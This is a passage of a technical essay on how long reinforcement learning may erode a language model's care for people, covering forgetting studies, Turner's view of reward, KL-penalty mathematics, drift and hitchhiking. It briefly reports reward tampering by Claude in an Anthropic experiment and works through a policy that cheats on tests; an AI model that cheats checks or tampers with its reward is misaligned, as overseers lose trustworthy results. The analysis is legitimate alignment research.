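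*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) examines published models that had gone through much more training. The researchers compared nearly 30 pairs of models, before and after a stage of training, on about 100 sets of questions. Average scores can hide forgetting, because learning one fact makes up for losing another, so they counted the questions that a model answered correctly before and wrongly after. They then subtracted the changes they would expect from guessing.

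Harmon and colleagues found that forgetting was usually low to moderate, and that larger models tended to forget less. Reasoning training that started from a base model produced large gains in mathematics and logic, moderate losses in general knowledge, and large losses in questions about culture. Heavy training of models that were already assistants gave mixed results that no single factor explained. The study groups reinforcement learning with imitation of reasoning, so its results don't isolate the effect of reward. Some apparent losses were failures to follow the answer format. In one model trained by reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, these failures accounted for most of a substantial decline across many subjects.

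Together with the smaller experiments, this suggests that wholesale forgetting is unlikely in ordinary post-training. Particular habits could still disappear, especially when another habit earns reward more reliably.

### Turner's argument that reward isn't the goal

The alignment researcher Alex Turner has argued since 2022 that training a model on reward doesn't necessarily make it want reward itself and care about people only as a means to it. Reward determines how strongly an update reinforces what the model just did, and the model doesn't need to think about reward at all.

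Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button when the robot puts trash in a can. At that moment, the robot's network is probably recognising trash and moving an arm, so the resulting update strengthens those processes. The update can't strengthen a desire for the button if the network has no such desire. If the robot later worked out what the button does, it would have a reason not to press it, because doing so would train the robot to care about the button instead of the trash.

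Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing systems that seek it, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people who mainly want to spread their genes. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever reliably goes with it in training, such as finishing the task.

The argument suggests that training should strengthen a model's concern for people if that concern regularly helps it do good work, as it might in the billing task. Training reinforces reward hacking in the same way, but this is consistent with Turner's view, because he distinguishes finding unintended ways to pass a task, which models often do, from tampering with the reward for its own sake. In an Anthropic experiment designed to lead Claude gradually toward changing its own reward function, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

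Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, because language models learn about reward from their pretraining text and so may already have thoughts about earning it that training can strengthen. He still predicts that standard reinforcement learning won't produce reward-seeking spontaneously. The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer Gwern, who argues that reward is the goal for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. This objection may matter less for language models, because Turner's argument is mainly about the family of algorithms that their developers use.

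Turner's argument mainly counts against the prediction that reward-seeking will replace every other motive. Even if he is right, a model's care could still erode, because a model can acquire ruthless habits without wanting reward. The AI 2027 scenario, in which useful subgoals become final goals, fits his account of learning quite well.

### How much a pass or fail can teach

The last argument is that reward carries too little information to rewrite a model's character, because each attempt provides at most one bit. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes an experiment in which a Llama model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, so the whole run could teach it no more than about 320,000 bits. Training only an add-on with 3 million parameters, while leaving the model's original 8 billion unchanged, worked as well as training the whole model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero,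 an early reasoning model, trained on 5.3 million attempts, so by the same reasoning its limit is 5.3 million bits.

Pretraining uses tens of trillions of tokens, and each can carry several bits. Training on reward could hardly replace everything a model learned about people from that much text. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes how its author first accepted this kind of reasoning, then struggled to explain why reinforcement learning kept working.

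Changing a single trait takes far less information than rewriting a whole character. Suppose a model shows concern for the people affected in 95% of relevant cases, and training reduces this to 5%. The odds fall from 19:1 to 1:19. Measured in bits, the change in log-odds is

$$\log_2\frac{0.95}{0.05} - \log_2\frac{0.05}{0.95} = 2\log_2 19 \approx 8.5$$

This is about the same as the 8 bits in Byrnes's example for all training after pretraining. If one ten-thousandth of the 320,000 bits in the mathematics run had concerned a single trait, that would have been 32 bits. The comparison is rough, because log-odds measure how far a trait moves rather than how much a model must learn to move it, but the difference in scale is large. A trait also doesn't have to involve much of the network. In the image-recognition experiment in *RL's Razor*, the size of the change in the parameters predicted forgetting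 poorly, and small changes sometimes led to forgetting.

Training on outcomes can change a trait even if attempts that show it pass only slightly more or less often than attempts that don't. Suppose attempts that show concern pass 40% of the time and attempts that don't pass 50% of the time, perhaps because concern takes up time. Training on only the passing attempts multiplies the odds of concern by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. After one round, the share of attempts that show concern falls from 95% to about 94%, which fits the claim that reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model. But a long run keeps adding new tasks. If the pass rates stay the same on each new set and the change carries over, the share falls below 5% after 27 rounds. If both kinds of attempt pass equally often, this kind of selection doesn't change the odds, however long the run lasts.

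## The case that it depends on what the reward favours

A third position, suggested by the arithmetic of selecting successful attempts, is that the effect of long reinforcement learning on care depends on whether care raises or lowers the reward, and on how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point.

Let δ be the expected reward of attempts that show a disposition minus the expected reward of otherwise similar attempts that lack it. A reward-orthogonal disposition has δ = 0, and a reward-conflicting one has a negative δ. If δ is positive, training strengthens the disposition.

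Which of these terms fits a trait depends on the training run. When a program checks only the final number, politeness to the user is probably reward-orthogonal. It becomes reward-conflicting if the developers also penalize length. Lambert gives INTELLECT-2 as an example of a model trained with a small length penalty throughout. If the penalty were 0.0001 per token, a 200-token passage about the customers a billing bug had overcharged would have δ = −0.02.

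### The best policy under a KL penalty

A model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible attempts at a task. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus a KL penalty, with the model at the start of the run as the reference policy:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

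Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for attempt $y$ at task $x$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the policy that maximises $J$, take the reference policy, multiply the probability of each attempt by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

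Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$. When this replaces $r$ in the objective, the reference policy cancels out:

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$.

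*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the same formula holds whether the reward comes from human preferences or from a program. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution in physics and to work on control theory from the 2000s.

To see what happens to a trait, add up the probabilities of all attempts that show it (T) and compare them with the rest:

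$$\frac{\pi^*(T)}{\pi^*(\text{not } T)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(T)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{not } T)} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid T\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{not } T\big]}$$

If the trait adds a constant δ to the reward of every attempt that shows it, and has no other connection with reward, the last fraction equals $e^{\delta/\beta}$. In natural logarithms,

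$$\text{log-odds after training} = \text{log-odds before training} + \frac{\delta}{\beta}$$

Suppose again that a model shows concern in 95% of its attempts, or odds of 19 to 1. With δ = −0.02 and β = 0.01, the log-odds fall by 2. The odds become 19 × e⁻² ≈ 2.57 to 1, so the model shows concern in about 72% of its attempts. The table shows the result for other penalties.

| β | Share if δ = −0.02 | Share if δ = 0 | Share if δ = +0.02 |
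|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.9% | 95% | 95.1% |
| 0.04 | 92% | 95% | 96.9% |
| 0.01 | 72% | 95% | 99.3% |
| 0.005 | 26% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 0.001 | about 4 in 100 million | 95% | almost 100% |

Developers use β values across most of this range. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common choice with verifiable rewards and treats 1 as a stress test. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, β starts at 0.005, drops to 0.001 and then to zero. The same small reduction in reward could therefore barely affect a trait under one recipe and almost eliminate it under another.

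The scale of the reward matters as much as β, because only their ratio enters the formula. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation, which was 0.484 in the billing example, roughly doubles the effective δ, which has about the same effect as halving β.

### What happens without a penalty

The formula gives the end point of training, and a real run may stop well before it. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models the path instead. In its simplest case, the penalty pulls a trait's log-odds, ℓ, back toward their starting value at a rate proportional to β. Adding a steady push of δ from the reward gives

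$$\frac{d\ell}{dt} = \delta - \beta\,(\ell - \ell_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \ell(t) = \ell_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{\delta}{\beta}\left(1 - e^{-\beta t}\right)$$

If β > 0, the log-odds settle at the value derived above. If β = 0, they follow $\ell(t) = \ell_{\mathrm{ref}} + \delta t$, which has no limit. With δ = −0.02, the trait goes from 95% to 5% in about 294 units of training time, where the length of a unit depends on the learning rate. With a disadvantage one tenth as large, it takes ten times as long. Without a penalty, even a tiny steady disadvantage can in principle drive out a trait, and its size determines only how much training that takes.

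Actual training would probably be slower at first. When a model shows a trait 95% of the time, all the attempts in about two-thirds of groups of eight will show it. Comparing attempts within such a group can't reveal whether the trait lowers the reward.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that with a pass-or-fail reward and no penalty, every policy that always passes gets the same score. If a trait doesn't affect whether an answer passes, the objective therefore doesn't favour keeping it at 95% over letting it fall to 5%. The trait could still fade for other reasons, such as chance or a tendency to settle on a few successful answers.

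Many recent recipes set β to zero. According to Lambert in *Lecture 10*, the developers of GLM-5, a large open model, removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses no reference policy. In TMax, a recipe Lambert worked on for agents that operate a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version has none. However, DeepSeek-R1 kept its penalty, as Lambert notes in *Q&A 3*.

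The learning rate, clipping and the length of training still limit how far such a model moves. The learning rate sets the size of each step. Clipping stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set proportion. But clipping measures change from the version of the model that made the attempts, and that version is constantly replaced. With a limit of 20%, a token's probability could still rise more than tenfold in 13 updates. GLM-5 and Kimi K3 use newer methods that ignore tokens on which the model has drifted too far, but these also measure drift from a recent version. Because clipping limits the speed of change and not the total, the only remaining limit is the length of training.

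Drift doesn't always keep growing. Lambert shows a run of about a million attempts on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with β = 0, in which reward kept climbing while the KL divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated. This is mildly reassuring, but the divergence is measured over the whole policy, so a large fall in a single trait would be easy to miss.

### Where the assumptions fail

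The simple formula assumes that a trait changes the reward of every attempt by the same amount. A length penalty roughly fits this assumption, but a pass-or-fail reward doesn't. Suppose attempts that show concern pass 48% of the time and the others pass 50%. The average difference in reward is again −0.02, but the effect on the trait depends on how well the model can learn which attempts will pass.

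If the model can learn this perfectly, the trait barely changes. Dymetman shows that as β approaches zero, the optimum becomes the starting model with its failing attempts filtered out, which is the same policy as in the theorem from *RL's Razor*. Filtering multiplies the odds of concern by 0.48/0.50, so its share falls only from 95% to 94.8%.

If the model can't predict which attempts will pass, it can raise its score only by showing concern less often. The share then depends on the average reward, so the δ/β formula applies again, and at β = 0.001 the share falls to 4 in 100 million. Real models are somewhere in between. Early in a run, a model can probably gain more by correcting its mistakes than by dropping a habit that slightly lowers its score. Once few correctable mistakes remain, the habit's effect on the score may matter more.

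Traits are also usually correlated with other things that affect reward. Concern for customers, for example, might go with careful work, which affects the possible scores. Suppose careful repairs always score 0.6, while careless ones score 1 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so careful work scores far better on average. With β = 1, training raises the share of careful work from 95% to about 97%. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.04, the share falls below 1%, provided the model can learn which careless repairs succeed. A weak penalty gives almost all the weight to the highest rewards, so training can make a trait rare even when work with that trait scores better on average.

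The reward for a trait can also differ between kinds of task. Suppose showing concern raises the reward by 0.02 in customer support and lowers it by 0.02 in coding, with β = 0.01. A model that can distinguish the two would show concern in 99.3% of support conversations and 72% of coding tasks. A model that treated them alike would stay at 95% in both if the tasks were equally common, because the average effect on reward would be zero. Capable models can presumably distinguish such tasks, so their concern may come to depend on the setting, much like the compromise that Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought likely.

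Finally, the derivation applies only to the tasks in training, but models generalise beyond them. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained Mistral and four sizes of Qwen model, from 3 to 32 billion parameters, to behave safely. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics with many settings and no penalty for drift. The further a model moved from its starting point, the lower it scored on both safety and helpfulness, although neither was related to the mathematics. Larger models lost less, but at a KL divergence of about 0.3 per token, helpfulness had nearly collapsed in every model.

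A trait can therefore have δ = 0 on every training task and still weaken, because the network stores it close to something that training changes. Generalisation can also protect a trait. If a model learns honesty as one habit across many tasks, rewarding honest work on some tasks may preserve honesty on others where it isn't rewarded.

### How much good behaviour comes from staying close to the base model

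If training changes a model only a little, most of the model's good conduct must come from the starting model. Researchers disagree about how much of that conduct this explains.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty seems to work mainly because it keeps the policy close to the starting model, rather than because it maximises reward. They read the formula for the optimum as a Bayesian update, in which the starting model is the prior and $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the evidence. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the texts with the highest reward, even if the reward describes exactly what people want. They point out that reinforcement learning without the penalty produces repetitive, degenerate text, while methods that only minimise a divergence from a target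 policy work about as well as reinforcement learning with the penalty.

This matters for care because no reward describes good conduct completely. A grader that only checks whether a bill is correct will miss a repair that exposes customers' addresses. A model that stays near human text may still avoid exposing them, because people usually avoid it. The idea resembles quantilization, an older AI safety proposal. A quantilizer picks at random from the better-scoring plans that a trusted source, such as a person, might have produced, instead of taking the plan with the highest score.

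Others regard the penalty as a temporary aid. They argue that for many tasks people want the best action rather than a range of plausible ones, and that developers can reward variety directly if it matters. In their view, the penalty mainly keeps the model exploring and stops it from producing text that the reward model scores wrongly. A program that checks answers is harder to exploit than a reward model, and Lambert agrees that this is largely why developers drop the penalty when rewards are verifiable. He adds that models learned mathematics during the training of Tülu 3 without getting worse at unrelated tasks.

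Another difficulty is that KL divergence compares the probabilities of texts, and a harmful plan can be almost as probable as a harmless one. Suppose the starting model would cheat on a test in 1% of attempts. A policy that always cheated in those same ways would have a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6, from the starting model. At β = 0.04, the penalty would be about 0.18. If cheating raised the pass rate from 50% to 100%, the gain of 0.5 would outweigh that penalty. At β = 1, the penalty would be 4.6, which is larger than any possible gain from a pass-or-fail reward. A moderate penalty is therefore good at preventing gibberish, which has an extremely low probability under the starting model, but much worse at preventing a fluent argument for cheating.

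The results from Sabbaghi and colleagues support the view that distance from the starting model matters, since safety fell as the models moved further from it. But an explicit penalty on that distance can't explain good conduct in models such as GLM-5 and Kimi K3, whose developers didn't use one in this kind of training. Their good conduct would have to come from the small changes that reinforcement learning tends to make anyway, from training that ended before much eroded, or from rewards for behaving well. Published results don't yet distinguish between these explanations. Staying close to the starting model probably matters most where the reward doesn't depend on conduct, and can do little where the reward strongly favours bad conduct and the penalty is weak.

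### Features of a training regime that should matter

If the conditional view is right, two models with the same amount of reinforcement learning could end up with very different characters. To predict what happens to a trait, one would want to know at least the following:

- Whether the trait raises or lowers reward, and by how much. A researcher can estimate δ by comparing the scores of attempts that are similar except for the trait. A difference of 0.02 is hard to detect. With pass rates near 50%, it takes roughly 10,000 attempts of each kind to measure it reliably, so a cost large enough to remove a trait could go unnoticed.
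- What anchors the model, and whether the anchor moves. Developers sometimes replace the reference policy with the latest version of the model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that if each stage reaches its optimum, the policy after *i* stages is the same as with the original reference and a penalty of β/*i*. With δ = −0.02 and β = 0.04, one stage lowers a trait from 95% to 92%, but ten stages lower it to about 11%. Each stage would look harmless if the developers compared the model only with its immediate predecessor.
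- How long the training lasts. In *AGPO* (2026), a mathematics model did best with no penalty, but its performance declined noticeably when training continued for hundreds of steps. The smaller model in *ReToolSQL* lost most of the variety in its answers within 40 steps without a penalty, and its accuracy then stalled. A gradually weakening penalty let it keep learning past step 100. Both results concern skill rather than care, but they show that a short run can be a poor guide to a longer one.
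- How varied the tasks are. If a run contains only coding, a habit that slows down coding loses reward everywhere. A wider mixture may include tasks where the same habit helps, though a model that recognises the difference could still learn to drop it where it costs something.
- What character the model has at the start. Sabbaghi and colleagues argue that two models can behave equally safely while one is much more fragile. Their method trains the starting model so that nearby policies also score well, and the resulting models kept more of their safety after later imitation and reinforcement learning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, found that models trained to judge whether their own answers were safe gained more from later reinforcement learning than models trained to imitate safe answers. That later training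 rewarded safety, so the result shows that a good start helps reward build a trait, but not that the trait would last without reward.

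## Can a disposition fade when reward ignores it?

According to the δ/β formula, a trait that doesn't affect reward keeps its starting share however long training lasts. But the formula describes an ideal end point. In a real run, the model learns from a limited number of random attempts and stores every skill and habit in the same parameters. This can change a trait's share even when the trait has no effect on reward. In other cases, the share changes because the trait slightly affects reward in a way nobody intended, so it only appears to be reward-orthogonal.

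### Weight decay

The mechanism closest to plain disuse is weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Reward keeps rebuilding the parameters that successful attempts need, so in a long enough run an unrewarded trait could fade while rewarded skills stay. With learning rate η and decay coefficient λ, *n* steps multiply a parameter that nothing else changes by

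$$(1-\eta\lambda)^n \approx e^{-\eta\lambda n}$$

Weight decay has a negligible effect in reinforcement learning at learning rates close to 10⁻⁶. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a weight decay coefficient of 0.1, for example, 10,000 steps shrink a parameter by about 0.1%, and halving it would take about 7 million steps. A learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is more typical of pretraining, would shrink it by 26% in 10,000 steps.

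Weight decay can also pull a model back toward its starting point. This happens when developers train only a small add-on and leave the original parameters unchanged, because the decay then shrinks only the add-on.

### Random drift

Suppose concern for customers has no effect on whether a repair passes. In one group of eight attempts, four show concern. By chance, three of those pass and only one of the others does, so the update makes concern more likely. On the next task, the attempts without concern may happen to pass more often, and the update would then make concern less likely. *Rate or Fate?* compares this to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is when it neither helps nor harms.

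In the simplest model, the probability of the trait, $p$, wanders without bias until it reaches 0 or 1 and then stays there. Its average never changes, so the average at the end must equal the starting value:

$$p_0 = 1\times P(\text{universal}) + 0\times P(\text{lost})$$

On this model, drift therefore tends to preserve common traits and lose rare ones. A trait that starts at 95% has a 95% chance of becoming universal and a 5% chance of disappearing, and these chances are reversed for a trait that starts at 5%.

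The model assumes that the run is long enough to reach 0 or 1, that no other task moves the trait, and that a lost trait never returns. It also assumes that the probability itself wanders without bias, which is doubtful. In a simple two-way choice, the parameters set the log-odds, and lucky and unlucky updates average to zero in the log-odds instead. The chance of falling to a level $a$ before rising to a level $b$ is then

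$$P(a \text{ before } b) = \frac{b-\ell_0}{b-a}$$

where $\ell_0$ is the starting log-odds. Starting from 95%, the trait would fall to 5% before reaching 99.9% about 40% of the time. If the probability wandered without bias, this would happen only about 5% of the time. Drift is therefore a less dependable protector of common traits than the simplest model suggests.

Neither calculation shows how long the wandering takes. *Rate or Fate?* shows that the noise is proportional to the learning rate and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of attempts per task. Averaging over tasks also reduces the noise. If one parameter controlled concern on every task, a batch of 512 tasks with eight attempts each would have about 1/64 the noise of a single attempt.

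The disadvantage of a shared parameter is that any drift affects every task at once. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) studies such drift in a toy model that rewards whichever answer wins a majority vote. The starting preferences are exactly balanced, so only sampling noise can start a collapse onto one answer. But majority voting reinforces whichever answer chance has favoured, so drift is probably more dangerous in this model than when a program checks the answers.

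Training with random rewards can raise a real model's accuracy. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded attempts at arithmetic problems by coin toss. They compared two checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from early in midtraining. Both trained on the same stored attempts with the same random rewards, in 16 runs of 500 steps. When the attempts came from the midtraining checkpoint, that checkpoint started at 13.5% accuracy and gained 13.7 points on average, with its best run reaching 57%. The pretraining checkpoint started at 2.5% and gained only 2.9 points on average.

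A coin-toss reward carries no information about which answers are right, yet average accuracy changed, and runs from the same checkpoint ended with very different accuracies. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never went above 23%. The effect of noise evidently depends on the behaviour the prompt brings out. These experiments measured a skill with a lot of room to improve, so it is unclear whether a disposition the model already shows 95% of the time would change in the same way.

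The effect also varies between models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews earlier work in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Qwen may have memorised some of the benchmark during pretraining.

Another possible explanation is that clipping favours behaviour that is already common. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points out that with a 20% limit on increases, a token with a probability of 0.10 is clipped above 0.12, while a token at 0.85 would be clipped only above 1.02, which no probability can reach. Even unbiased noise could therefore steadily push the model toward common habits. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes conflicting findings about whether this bias explains the gains, and *Checking the Checkers* treats the question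 as open.

### Loss of output variety

Training can also favour one habit over another when both lead to success. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, analyse a model with several kinds of passing solution and no KL penalty. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ both pass, the expected change in their log-ratio at each step is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\right] = \eta A^{+}K\,\big(\pi(y_1)-\pi(y_2)\big)$$

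where $K$ is the number of attempts per task and $A^+$ is the advantage of a passing attempt. The commoner solution appears in more of the attempts, so it gets more of the update and becomes commoner still.

Suppose 57% of attempts pass and show concern, 3% pass without showing it, and 40% fail. Training that rewards passing then makes concern even more common among the passing attempts. If the 57% and 3% were swapped, the same training would eliminate concern.

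Filtering out failures would preserve the ratio between the two kinds of success, but reinforcement learning without a KL penalty can change it. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that, in a simple choice among equally good options, training without the penalty ends with only one of them. With the penalty, the good options keep their starting proportions, as they would under filtering.

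Both analyses give each kind of solution its own adjustable parameter. If a single parameter controlled concern in both passing and failing attempts, and concern didn't affect success, the parameter's average update would be zero, leaving only random drift. Real networks probably fall between these two cases. The winner-takes-all pattern does resemble Zhao and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning amplified one solution format and suppressed the others.

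Rare behaviour is especially vulnerable because training can only reward behaviour that appears in the model's sampled attempts. If a model volunteers a warning in 1% of attempts, only 7.7% of groups of eight attempts will contain one. Lochab and colleagues show that a solution much rarer than 1 in $K$ gets almost no positive signal and loses probability as other solutions become more likely. Penalties for failure can make this worse. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", in which making one output less likely also moves probability from other unlikely outputs to the most likely ones.

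A warning can also be rare because the situation that calls for it is rare. If a model would warn people in 95% of emergencies but training contains no emergencies, this mechanism doesn't affect the model's tendency to warn.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much variety disappears at each stage of post-training. They compared checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 15 kinds of task. They scored variety by how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. The table shows the changes as percentages of the base model's variety.

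| Version of Olmo 3 | Imitation | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, trained straight from the base model | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Imitation caused most of the loss of variety. The Think version, which was trained to imitate the reasoning of only two other models, lost 78% of its variety on prompts about contested values. Reinforcement learning had little effect on average but caused large losses on some tasks. In the Instruct version, it removed 37% of the base model's variety on school mathematics, apparently because the reward concentrated the answers on one method.

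Other measurements conflict on whether reinforcement learning narrows a model at all. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) measured the chance that at least one of up to ten attempts succeeds, before and after such training. It found no consistent loss, because this chance usually rose along with single-attempt accuracy. But ten attempts will often miss a behaviour that appears once in fifty, so the test detects the loss of common methods better than the loss of rare ones.

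This mechanism probably weakens care most where considerate responses, such as unrequested warnings, were already uncommon. Where most attempts already show concern, the same concentration should usually preserve it.

### Interference between tasks

A model's parameters are shared, so an update on a coding task can change how it talks to a grieving user. Let $\ell$ be the log-odds that the model shows concern in that conversation. After a step on eight attempts $y_i$ at coding task $x$, the change is approximately

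$$\Delta\ell \approx \frac{\eta}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} A_i\;\nabla_\theta\ell\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

The dot product measures the overlap of two gradients. It is positive if the parameter change that makes attempt $i$ more likely also makes concern more likely in the conversation, and negative if that change makes concern less likely.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a similar formula for supervised training to study over-refusal, where models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) derives a version for reinforcement learning and splits the overlap into two parts. One part depends on how similar the model's internal features are in the two contexts. The average similarity between different samples was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means that the features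 point in the same direction. Updates can therefore spread well beyond the task that produced them. Tomihari argues that this makes models more confident in general, because rewarding a token in one context tends to raise its probability in others.

However, high similarity alone isn't enough to change a trait. When training compares each attempt with the group average, the advantages in a group sum to zero, so if all eight attempts overlap equally with concern, their effects on it cancel. The net effect depends on the covariance between advantage and overlap, so the trait changes only if passing attempts overlap with it differently from failing ones.

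The total effect depends on whether these changes are consistently in the same direction. Suppose each step changes the log-odds of concern by 0.0005. If every change is downward, concern falls from 95% to 5% in about 11,800 steps. If each change is randomly up or down, the log-odds typically shift by only about 0.05 in total over the same number of steps, which would leave concern between 94% and 96%.

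Measurements suggest that interference from imitation is often large and one-sided, while interference from reinforcement learning is usually small. Chen and colleagues found far less forgetting after reinforcement learning than after imitation, although a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm still lowered one Llama model's score on other tasks by 7.7 points. Sabbaghi and colleagues measured another case of interference, a loss of safety after unrelated mathematics training.

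In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) used five sets of harmful requests to measure how often Qwen models complied before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code. The average rate of harmful answers fell by 3.2 points after this training, but rose by 24.8 points in models trained to imitate worked reasoning instead.

The average after reinforcement learning hides some losses. Some of the biggest improvements came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which began by giving harmful answers to 62.6% of the 1,000 requests in the largest set, so it had little safety to lose. All three models that started from an assistant version got somewhat worse on that set:

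| Starting model and training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |

The first two increases could be sampling error, but the third is nearly four standard errors. Results on the four smaller sets were mixed. Interference from reinforcement learning can therefore modestly weaken an installed trait even in fairly short training, though not in every model. None of these three studies tested care learned in pretraining.

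### Hitchhiking

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a trait that isn't itself rewarded if the trait tends to appear alongside rewarded behaviour. This is similar to what geneticists call hitchhiking, where a neutral gene spreads because it sits next to a useful one on the same chromosome.

Suppose a model has two working styles, one chatty and one terse. It uses the chatty style in 60% of attempts and shows concern in 95% of those. It uses the terse style in the other 40% and shows concern in 20% of those. Overall, it shows concern in 65% of its attempts. The chatty style passes 40% of the time and the terse style 60%, and within each style concern has no effect on passing. If training keeps only the attempts that pass, the two styles become equally common and the share showing concern falls to 57.5%. After ten such rounds on new tasks with the same pass rates, that share is about 22%,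 because the chatty style has almost disappeared.

If a researcher compared pass rates without recording the style, attempts with concern would pass about 42% of the time and the rest 58%, so concern would seem to lower the pass rate. Comparing only attempts in the same style would show no difference, and the researcher would wrongly expect the trait to survive.

Cho and colleagues give a general formula for this effect on the tasks in training. Let $s$ be the probability that a given kind of attempt shows the trait, $g$ the probability that it passes, and $w = e^{g/\beta}$ the weight it gets under a KL penalty. At the optimum, the average change in the trait is

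$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]}$$

If the trait and success are statistically independent, their covariance is zero and the trait does not change. But independence is a strong assumption. Attempts that differ in care probably also differ in length, thoroughness and how readily the model stops, and any of these could affect success.

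*PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as a filter on styles. Styles that lead to correct answers more often become more probable, even though the reward program doesn't measure style. The researchers trained a model on school mathematics and tested how consistently it stayed in character during role-play. Its score fell from 3.19 to 3.06 after this training, but rose to 3.41 when they assigned varied personas during the same kind of training.

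The drop is small, and staying in character is different from caring about people. The improvement with varied personas is still encouraging, because it suggests developers can preserve a range of styles by including them in training. Hitchhiking can also strengthen a trait. If considerate attempts tend to be more thorough, rewarding thorough work may also make the model more considerate. In emergent misalignment, a more dramatic case of one trait bringing others with it, training on insecure code brought out a malicious character.

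Of the mechanisms that can change a trait without reward directly penalizing it, hitchhiking can probably change a common trait the most, because it continues for as long as the trait correlates with success. Whether it strengthens or weakens the trait is hard to predict without knowing which traits occur together in a particular model.

### Hidden costs

Care can also lower reward in ways developers don't notice, for instance through a length penalty or a time limit. The trait then conflicts slightly with reward, even if it seems irrelevant to the task.

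Group relative policy optimization can magnify such a cost, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose all eight attempts pass, but the four that show concern are longer and score 0.99 instead of 1. The average is 0.995 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are

$$\frac{0.99-0.995}{0.005}=-1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1-0.995}{0.005}=+1$$

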